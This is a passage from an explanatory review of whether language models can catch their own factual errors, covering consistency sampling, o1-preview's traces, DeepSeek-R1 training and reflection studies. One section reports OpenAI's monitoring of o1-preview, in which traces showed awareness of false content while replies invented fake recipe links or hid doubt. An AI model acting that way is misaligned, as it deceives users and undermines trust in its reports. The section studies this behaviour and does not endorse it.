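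P(True) did worse than semantic entropy on unstable errors but much better on stable ones, so asking a model to judge an answer can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up when the model answers again. The advantage was smaller on science questions, where P(True) averaged only 0.61 on stable errors.

A second model helps because different models tend to make different stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. But using another model brings in outside knowledge, so it is no longer self-checking.

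In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for a sign of stable errors within a single model. They hypothesize that a model learns true facts from many different contexts and stable errors from a few unusual or faulty examples, which would make the errors more fragile. Their method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question, then measures how the noise affects the changes that training would make to the weights. It detected confident errors better than entropy did. The hypothesis fits popular myths less well, since a model may have read those in many contexts too. The method requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have.

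### How common stable errors are

Tan and colleagues counted stable and unstable errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but the number of stable ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing samples therefore catches a smaller share of the mistakes in larger models, because stable errors make up more of the total.

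Results from Ganesh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how common stable errors are. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the options or the worked examples, instead of sampling repeatedly. For each model, they report average accuracy and the share of questions on which its answer ever changed. If a model's answer to a question never changed, it was either always right or always wrong. The share of questions it always got right can't exceed its average accuracy, so subtracting both figures from 100% gives a minimum share of stable errors.

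| Model and test | Average accuracy | Answer changed at least once | Always the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 22.9% | at least 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 43.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, Med-HALT | 29.0% | 52.3% | at least 18.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 34.4% |

On TruthfulQA, at least 70% of each model's errors were stable. That share is unusually high because the test's questions are about popular misconceptions, which models pick up from their training text. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, at least about a quarter of GPT-NeoX's errors and half of Llama's were stable. Both models are old, and choosing from a short list makes it easier to repeat the same mistake, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot makes stable errors on open questions.

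Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detection methods measure consistency rather than correctness. Their statistical tests support the claim about consistency better than the claim about correctness. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 combinations of method and benchmark. They also differed between right and wrong answers in six of the 12, though never on TruthfulQA. So consistency is some evidence that an answer is right, except where a model has learned a popular falsehood.

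### Asking current models the same thing repeatedly

The best models of late 2026 still make unstable errors on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and other companies on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four closely related tasks. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

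The five best models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every group, but they averaged only 85.8% when all four tries had to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

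Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. The top models had some success on every group, so repeated attempts can probably expose many of their errors. This may not apply to remembered facts, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Evidence on factual questions comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day and analyzed the answers to 22 of the questions in detail. The topics ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question's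 wording changes.

The chatbots clearly failed that standard in only a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Changes over ten weeks are harder to interpret than changes between samples taken at the same time, because a company may have updated its chatbot between samples.

Full Fact found other problems that asking again might not reveal. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Several gave one rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If a chatbot leaves out the same exception every day, comparing its answers will not reveal the omission.

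## How o1-preview checks its reasoning

Comparing independent answers means running a model from the start each time. A reasoning model can instead try several approaches within one trace and check them as it goes, before the user sees anything. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It was an early version of o1 and came with a smaller, faster model, o1-mini.

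### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), only outlines the training. Reinforcement learning on its chain of thought taught o1 to "recognize and correct its mistakes", break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training questions or how it scored answers.

Two graphs show that o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong US high school mathematicians, rises steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time. Both graphs plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last.

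With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the AIME problems, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%. On GPQA's science questions, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 30 points in physics, 20 in chemistry and only 4 in biology. Perhaps the biology questions depend more on remembered facts and less on calculation, though OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

### One trace, check by check

OpenAI published complete traces for a few problems. In one, the user gives a coded phrase, "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx", says it means "Think step by step", and asks the model to decode a longer message. The Swedish version of the announcement, OpenAI's *Lära sig resonera med LLM:er* (2024), also includes GPT-4o's attempt. GPT-4o split the message into words, then asked the user for more rules.

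Each pair of coded letters stands for one letter, whose position in the alphabet is the average of the pair's positions. O is letter 15 and Y is letter 25, so "oy" averages 20, which is T. The table lists the checks o1-preview made while finding and applying this rule.

| What o1-preview wrote | What it checked this against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" has 18 letters | A count of each word | 15, so it silently dropped the 18 |
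| The code hides the phrase in every other letter | The word "Think" | No match |
| Adding or subtracting the values of O and Y gives the letter | T, which is 20 | 40 and 10, so no match |
| Averaging the values gives the letter | T, which is 20 | Match |
| Averaging works for the other 14 pairs | The rest of the known phrase | All match, after a false alarm about the letter I |
| The last word of the message splits into ten pairs | Its own count of 22 letters | It rejected the correct pairs, then recovered them |
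| The fourth word is "RS" | Ordinary English | It looked wrong, but decoding it again gave the same letters |
| The message is "There are three R's in strawberry" | The spelling of "strawberry" | True |

A check can introduce an error, as it did with the last word. "Mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz" has 20 letters, but o1-preview had written that it had 22, so it expected 11 pairs. Its first list contained the ten correct pairs, but it then wrote that it had missed some letters and replaced the list with a wrong one that included an extra X. It repeated the figure of 22 several times and tried different ways of pairing the letters. It reached 20 and returned to the correct pairs only when it numbered the letters one by one.

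After one check, o1-preview changed a correct intermediate result to a wrong one, and after a more careful check it corrected the mistake. It left both checks out of its reply to the user and presented the averaging rule in five steps, as if it had reached the rule directly.

In most of these checks, the model compared a guess with something definite, such as the known phrase or a count of letters. A question about who won an award in 2010 provides nothing like that, so the model can only check a name against its own memory.

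OpenAI also picked this example for a product announcement. The example shows that o1-preview could find and fix an error in its reasoning, but not how often such checks changed its final answers.

### A single stretch of text

In the published traces, o1-preview never erases what it has written. When it finds a mistake, it writes "Wait" and continues from there, so the mistake stays in its input. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification avoids this by leaving the draft out of the input when the model answers its verification questions.

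OpenAI has published nothing showing that a separate verifier or second model judged o1-preview's reasoning while it answered. Its announcement mentions a "learned scoring function", but only for special test runs. In one, the function ranked 1,000 of o1's answers to each AIME problem, which raised the score to 93%, from 74% with a single answer per problem. In another, it helped choose which programs to submit to an international programming contest. ChatGPT used a separate model to summarize the reasoning traces for users, but OpenAI does not say that this model checked them.

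Outsiders at first suspected a more elaborate method. Around the time of the launch, the Interconnects newsletter post *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* guessed that o1 wrote several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them itself. One clue was the price of $60 per million output tokens, which seemed high for a model probably no larger than GPT-4o. The post also reported that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system".

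By December 2024 the newsletter Interconnects had changed its view. Its post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) describes o1 as just one long chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer* agrees that o1 runs no explicit search algorithm, and argues that training made it better at searching within its own text. Both accounts are inferences, since OpenAI hasn't published the design, but they fit the traces and the representative's statement.

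### Why users saw only a summary

ChatGPT hid o1-preview's reasoning trace and showed a model-written summary instead. People could wait 30 seconds, a minute or longer for a reply, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*. Developers who paid by the token also paid for the hidden reasoning tokens.

OpenAI gave safety as its main reason for hiding the traces. It hoped to read them for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users text without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

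The summaries are poor evidence of what o1-preview checked. *o1* (2024), a collection of material about the model, quotes OpenAI telling developers that there was "no guarantee of faithfulness to the actual reasoning". A summary might mention a check that barely appeared in the trace, or leave out one that changed the answer. Outside researchers therefore couldn't count how often o1-preview corrected a wrong date before replying, or changed a right one to a wrong one. OpenAI has since retired the model from its API.

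### How a reward for the final answer can teach checking

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that produces similar behavior. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without worked examples. They started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and told it only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

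Each round of training used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, each with a trace and a final answer. Software scored the outputs by fixed rules, comparing answers to math problems with the known solution and running programs on test cases. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the markers properly. The software didn't score the reasoning itself.

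Next, the software compared each output with the others for the same question by calculating its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the 16 outputs) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here *r* is the output's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all the outputs use the markers properly. Each output with a right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each with a wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right outputs more likely and those in the wrong outputs less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one update. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every output gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

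This training can teach a model to recheck its work even though the software never rewards rechecking directly. Suppose most of the 16 traces contain the same algebra mistake and end in a wrong answer, but in one the model writes "Wait", repeats the step and gets it right. Only that trace earns a positive advantage, so the model becomes more likely to write "Wait" and repeat a step in similar situations. Training also reinforces the mistake in the successful trace, but discourages it in all the failed ones.

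During 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use "wait" far more often. In one trace about an equation with nested square roots, the model interrupts its work with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then works through the original equation again.

Reinforcement learning probably didn't create this habit from nothing. Guo and colleagues say that before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of written reasoning about math and code, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. If a model rechecks a step even occasionally, reinforcement learning can make it do so more often.

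Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, the version it released for general use, on thousands of example traces that included reflection and verification. People and another model had rewritten these traces in a conversational first-person style. Guo and colleagues warn that these vivid patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much. A phrase like "let me double-check" in one of R1's traces may therefore be partly stylistic.

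R1-Zero shows that rewarding correct final answers is enough to produce rechecking. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained o1-preview in the same way.

### Why obscure facts are harder to train on

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning relied mostly on problems that software can mark. These included 26,000 math problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, as well as programming tasks. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. *o1 a technical primer* guesses that OpenAI also relied heavily on code, math and standardized tests, since o1 improved most in areas like these.

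DeepSeek used other models to score R1's replies to a general set of prompts, which included factual questions, creative writing and role-play. It used those scores only in the last 400 rounds of R1's training. With more rounds, R1 could learn to exploit the scoring models' weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

Software can mark a short factual answer, such as the name "Michio Sugeno", about as easily as it can mark a number. It is harder for a model to learn something useful from the result. A habit of repeating algebra steps helps with new equations. Listing related people and events may help a model recall other facts that it has stored, but no habit can supply a name that isn't in its weights.

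Suppose a model can only guess who won an award, and guesses correctly 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 outputs is right is about 15%. If exactly one is right, its advantage is almost 4, more than twice the advantage each right output gets when four are right. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lucky guess and the reasoning before it. The model may learn who won that award, but this won't help it identify the winners of other awards.

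DeepSeek's rule for math problems would give "I don't know" a score of 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the rule were applied to trivia, it would encourage guessing, as most benchmarks do.

Training on reasoning problems can still improve factual answers. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on SimpleQA at several stages of training. It got 17.8% right after training on the rewritten traces and 28.2% after the first stage of reinforcement learning. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts they have already stored. But the figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so some of the gain could have come from attempting more questions. The gain also mostly made up for a loss, because R1-Zero, which never trained on the rewritten traces, scored 30.3%, compared with 30.1% for the finished R1.

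### o1-preview's factual scores

Wei and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini on SimpleQA alongside two OpenAI models without reasoning training. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 |
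| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 |

The share of questions answered wrongly was 12.7 percentage points lower for o1-preview than for GPT-4o. The share answered correctly was 4.5 points higher and the share left unanswered was 8.2 points higher, so abstention accounts for about two-thirds of the drop in wrong answers. Of the two smaller models, o1-mini had a share of wrong answers 27 points lower than GPT-4o mini's, but its share of right answers was also slightly lower, so abstention accounts for the entire drop.

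In its post about the test, OpenAI suggests that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer. The scores are consistent with that, but they come from different models rather than one model tested with and without reasoning. OpenAI may also have trained the o1 models differently in other ways. Wei and colleagues also wrote SimpleQA to be hard for GPT-4o, which may explain some of o1-preview's lead.

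There is separate evidence that how consistently o1-preview gave an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was right. Wei and colleagues asked the models each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For o1-preview, the two roughly matched, so answers it gave 60 times out of 100 were right about 60% of the time. None of the other models came as close. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, though, the models consistently overstated it.

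The o1 system card, a safety report OpenAI (2024) published on launch day, gives slightly different SimpleQA figures for o1-preview: 42% right and 44% wrong. It also reports results on BirthdayFacts, which asks for people's birthdays. GPT-4o gave a wrong date 45% of the time and o1-preview 32%. In a third test, which used open-ended requests such as short biographies, OpenAI checked the answers against Wikipedia and found an average of 0.82 false statements from GPT-4o and 0.78 from o1-preview.

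The card doesn't report how many birthdays the models got right, so o1-preview may just have declined to answer more often. It also doesn't count the true statements in the biographies. The difference between the models on the biographies is small, and readers would most want a model to catch its own errors in long answers.

OpenAI also reported anecdotal feedback that o1-preview and o1-mini hallucinated more than the models without reasoning, and said its tests left out fields such as chemistry. Outside experts it asked to look for risks noted that o1-preview's more detailed answers made it more convincing in some fields, which could lead people to trust its errors.

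o1-preview was sometimes less likely than GPT-4o to indicate that a question couldn't be answered. OpenAI tested both models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some of these questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". On those questions, GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time and o1-preview 63%.

### Doubts that stayed in the trace

A model may notice a problem in its reasoning without correcting the answer or telling the user. For the system card, OpenAI had GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and replies for deception. GPT-4o flagged 811. In 389 cases, the reply contained false information and the trace had some evidence that o1-preview, in OpenAI's words, "was aware" of this. Most of these cases involved requests for references, such as articles or websites, that the model couldn't look up.

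In one example, a user who has been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The trace includes a note that the model can't retrieve real web addresses, followed by the conclusion that it should write plausible ones. The reply lists 12 recipes that don't exist, with links.

In another 18 cases, o1-preview gave a confident answer after expressing doubt in its trace. In one, a user asked for a word that fitted six obscure clues. The model settled on "magic", wrote that it couldn't be sure, and considered "battle" and "hope". Its reply presented "magic" as the answer and explained how the word fitted the clues, without mentioning any doubt.

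The 389 cases make up only 0.38% of the traces, and the counts are rough, because GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when OpenAI tested it on a small set of examples. The counts also don't measure how often o1-preview got facts wrong, since GPT-4o was used to detect deception and could easily have missed an error that wasn't flagged in the trace. But in the brownie example, self-checking had already identified the information o1-preview lacked, which was the difficult part. An honest reply would only have had to repeat this.

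### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published hallucination figures for two newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in their system card. It tested them on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, and compared them with the full o1 rather than o1-preview. The last column of the table is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Test and model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) |
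|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, and o4-mini gave three times as many. News stories reported that OpenAI's newest models hallucinated far more than its older ones. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have published any more details about PersonQA.

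OpenAI said that smaller models such as o4-mini know less and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. The PersonQA figures support this. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, o3 attempted nine more per 100, with two more right and seven more wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, o1 scores higher than o3 on both tests.

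This account doesn't explain why o3 abstains less than o1, and OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause. Reasoning alone can't explain this, since o1-preview abstained more than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Training that rewards guessing could have caused the difference, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained o3 that way.

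## Whether self-checks inside a trace correct anything

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its trace, writes something like "Wait, let me check", and continues for hundreds of tokens. The extra text may fix a mistake or only repeat the answer. To find out which, researchers compare the first answer the model reaches in the trace with its final answer.

### The first answer and the last

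*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 3,427 traces for mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that offered a possible final answer. People checked 100 traces and agreed with 94% of the 426 answers this model had marked in them.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. If the right answer is 15 and a trace gives 12, then 15, then 15 again, the first reflection corrects an error and the second only confirms the result. In the traces they studied, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage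 points.

Those figures understate how useful the checks were, because a reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. If 80% of a model's first answers and 83% of its final answers are right, it corrected at least 15% of its wrong first answers. The method also doesn't measure checks a model makes before it has an answer. Most of o1-preview's checks on the coded phrase came before it had decoded the message, so Kang and colleagues would count them as part of the first attempt.

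Still, the models did much of their checking on easy problems, where there was little to correct. They reached an answer early and then went over it repeatedly. On hard problems, they spent more of the trace getting to a first answer and reflected less afterwards.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a simpler way to find the first answer. Software splits the trace at words such as "Wait" and "But" and takes the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This needs no second model, but it misses any different answer the model gave earlier.

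Kang and colleagues also asked why training on traces full of reflections makes models better at mathematics. They cut traces after each candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each set, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. They suggest that reflections expose a model to several routes to the same solution, which would make them useful as training material even if they rarely change an answer.

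### Changes of direction

DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which a model stops and rethinks its approach, rather than just rechecking a result. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces for such shifts. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used, and tested them at regular points during training. All three models worked on mathematics problems, and the smallest also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way on a crowded grid.

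Software first picked out traces with phrases such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had changed its strategy in those traces, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. This search would have missed any change of strategy made without such a phrase. It found shifts in 6.3% of traces, and they did not become more helpful as training went on.

For the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.4% of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The results for each task are more informative.

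| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
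| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The DeepSeek-R1 row deserves little weight. The model's shift rate is given as 0.25% or less elsewhere in the paper, and its score of 54% is strangely low for a test on which, according to Kang and colleagues, the best models score above 95%.

In mathematics, shifts are clearly associated with wrong answers, partly because models change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the smallest model's attempts at the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8. The advantage on crosswords shrank from 11 points to 3, and the remaining 3 points could easily be chance. Even the 8-point gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model has more reason to change course when an attempt is already going badly.

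To test the effect of reconsidering more directly, the researchers put every question to the smallest model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, reconsidering would stop helping once half the first answers were right. On crosswords, the model corrected 7% of its wrong answers and changed 62% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by half a percentage point, but only because so few of its first answers were right.

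### Recovering from a planted mistake

Researchers can also test a model's checks by giving it a mistake to find. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening of a model's trace and let the model continue. Each opening was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated or slightly altered question, or an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. The main tests covered mathematics, science and programming, and used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

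Every kind of opening lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. Yet the large models almost always classified a text about an unrelated question as unhelpful when Yang and colleagues asked them only to judge whether it was helpful. The models were much worse at spotting wrong solutions, but the instructions had ruled out the most obvious check by telling them not to solve the problem themselves.

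Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the text contained a wrong solution or a full solution to an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

The researchers then read 30 failures in which the largest model had started from a short passage about an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its work but only checked steps within the wrong problem, and never detected that it was answering the wrong question. It detected this error in 16 of 30 successful cases.

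Tsui, by contrast, found that reasoning models had little or no trouble with errors inserted into their own replies. Most of Tsui's tasks were simple, while Yang and colleagues often planted a long line of reasoning that had already reached a conclusion. Some of the reasoning they planted was about an unrelated question, which is artificial because a model seldom starts solving a different problem on its own. The wrong solutions they planted are closer to what happens in practice.

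### Checking one invented fact against another

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when DeepSeek-R1 can check its answers only against its own memory. They asked it about RFCs, the numbered public documents that define internet standards. Each RFC has a known title, date and list of the older documents it replaces, so the answers are easy to verify.

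R1 answered every question five times. From 702 questions, the researchers kept 439 that it got wrong at least four times, in a consistent way. For comparison, they collected 500 questions that it answered correctly every time.

In one failure, R1 was asked which document RFC 3866 replaced. RFC 3866 is about language tags in directory services, but R1 wrote that it was about email headers, then tested each possible answer against this false description. It considered several older email standards, writing "Wait" before a number of them, and rejected each for plausible reasons. It then described a search result that confirmed the title it had invented, including an author and an employer. It wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

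Some of these checks were sensible. If RFC 3866 had been about email headers, comparing it with other email standards would have been a good way to find the answer. But R1 never seriously checked whether the title was right.

Traces that ended in wrong answers contained an average of 9.3 reflections, compared with 4.4 in the comparison group, and more than twice as many phrases such as "but wait". Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces early errors. The RFC 3866 trace fits that conclusion, but the averages don't establish it. The comparison questions were mostly about why a standard works as it does, whereas the failures came from questions about details such as dates and document numbers. A model may also reflect more when it lacks the answer. R1 repeated each key claim only slightly more often in the wrong traces, 1.42 times compared with 1.31.

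R1 caught many of its own errors. In the traces that ended in wrong answers, it made nearly seven false claims on average, later corrected 42% of them and rejected another 13%. These rates probably understate how well the checks work, because Lu and colleagues chose traces with wrong answers, which excluded any trace where R1 caught every error.

### False statements in the question

Lu and colleagues also wrote 863 questions that each contained three false statements. To pass a question, R1 had to correct all three statements in all five of its answers. It passed only 92 questions, or 10.7%. Even a model that corrected each statement 86% of the time, independently, would pass only about 10%. On the questions R1 failed, it still corrected or rejected 74% of the false statements.

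One question was why a checksum, which detects accidental damage to data, is needed to stop attackers from forging a security code. R1's trace contains the right objection, that the security code is supposed to prevent forgery by itself. R1 then invents ways the checksum might matter and accepts the premise. As with the invented recipe links in o1-preview's brownie answer, the model identified the problem but did not correct its answer.

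### Correcting an error at its source

If one false claim causes the later errors in a trace, correcting it early should fix the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 40 traces with wrong answers. They found the first false claim in each and inserted a correction before it, in its place or after it, worded like the model's own thinking. They then deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there.

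The model accepted 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the attempts removed the error from the final answer. Corrections placed before the first false claim had the most influence on what followed. The model sometimes made a new error, whether it had accepted the correction or rejected it.

The researchers attribute this to poor self-knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that the model still lacked the fact it needed. For example, giving it the real title of RFC 3866 doesn't supply the name of the document that RFC 3866 replaced. Also, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 continued the traces, and it probably stores fewer facts than the full model that wrote them.

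The researchers inserted a false claim into each of 30 traces that had reached correct answers. Sometimes the claim carried through to the final answer, and sometimes the model dropped it after a few steps and finished much as before. A model can therefore recover from a false claim in its trace when it has the knowledge to reject it.

### Finding errors in finished text

Reasoning is more clearly useful when a model checks a finished text someone else has supplied. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, a test built by planting errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. A model has to judge whether a passage contains a false statement, or say it is unsure, and then find and correct the error. On average, five Qwen3 models did better at finding and correcting errors with reasoning switched on.

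One passage contained the false claim that Samsung's television service runs on an operating system called webOS. With reasoning, a model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. Another passage had a university in "Prague, Hungary", and the model corrected the city to Budapest. Reasoning also kept the model from flagging the director of a 2014 film as an error when the passage had named the right person.

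These are real corrections from memory, but the task is easier than checking one's own answer. The passage puts "Samsung" and "webOS" side by side, which may be enough for a model to recall LG. The models also weren't reviewing their own recent mistakes, which Kadavath and colleagues found harder for models to judge. Web search usually helped the Qwen3 models more than reasoning did. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 85% of the English passages correctly, with an "uncertain" verdict counting as half right.

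HaluCheck also includes descriptions of people and things that don't exist. On these, reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by making them answer "uncertain" less often and "false" more often. That isn't clearly an improvement, because every one of these descriptions is false, so a model that labels everything false gets full marks. Qwen3-8B scored 96% on the English descriptions but only 54% on the passages about real things, which included both true and false ones.

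### Doubts expressed in the trace

A trace can also be useful as evidence, even when the model's checks don't change the answer. In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) examined biographies written by reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Another model sorted the factual sentences in each trace into speculation, low certainty and high certainty. Software then checked the facts in both the trace and the biography against Wikipedia.

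Facts that a model stated with high certainty in its trace were more likely to appear in the biography and, for models with at least 8 billion parameters, more likely to be true. Speculative facts were only slightly less likely to be included. Removing facts that rested on speculation could raise the share of true statements, but it would shorten the biography.

Xu also had the models judge each fact as true or false. They did better when given the fact alone than when also given the full trace. Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid the draft during verification. However, a small classifier trained for the task did best when given the fact and the sentences that supported it. Perhaps a model is more likely to judge a fact true after reading its own long trace, while a few relevant sentences still contain signs of doubt that a separate program can use. Xu presents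 these results as preliminary and gives no figures for them.

### Reasoning models that rarely say "I don't know"

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models declined fewer of the questions they couldn't answer than ordinary models of the same size did, although a model that notices its own doubts should decline more. They tested the models on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, some with false premises. The last column of the table covers questions that only the reasoning model attempted.

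| Models compared | Declined by the ordinary model | Declined by the reasoning model | Right on the extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and DeepCoder 14B | 1,136 | 103 | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B and Skywork 32B | 2,492 | 63 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 480 | 81 | 11.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model got roughly 80 of its extra attempts right and 2,350 wrong. On questions that both 32B models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical, at about 17%. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), but it got nearly eight of its extra questions wrong for each one it got right.

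The prompt may partly explain this. It asked for a "best guess" and a confidence score, so a reasoning model that always answered followed the instructions more closely than one that declined. Not all reasoning models behave this way, since o1-preview declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o did.

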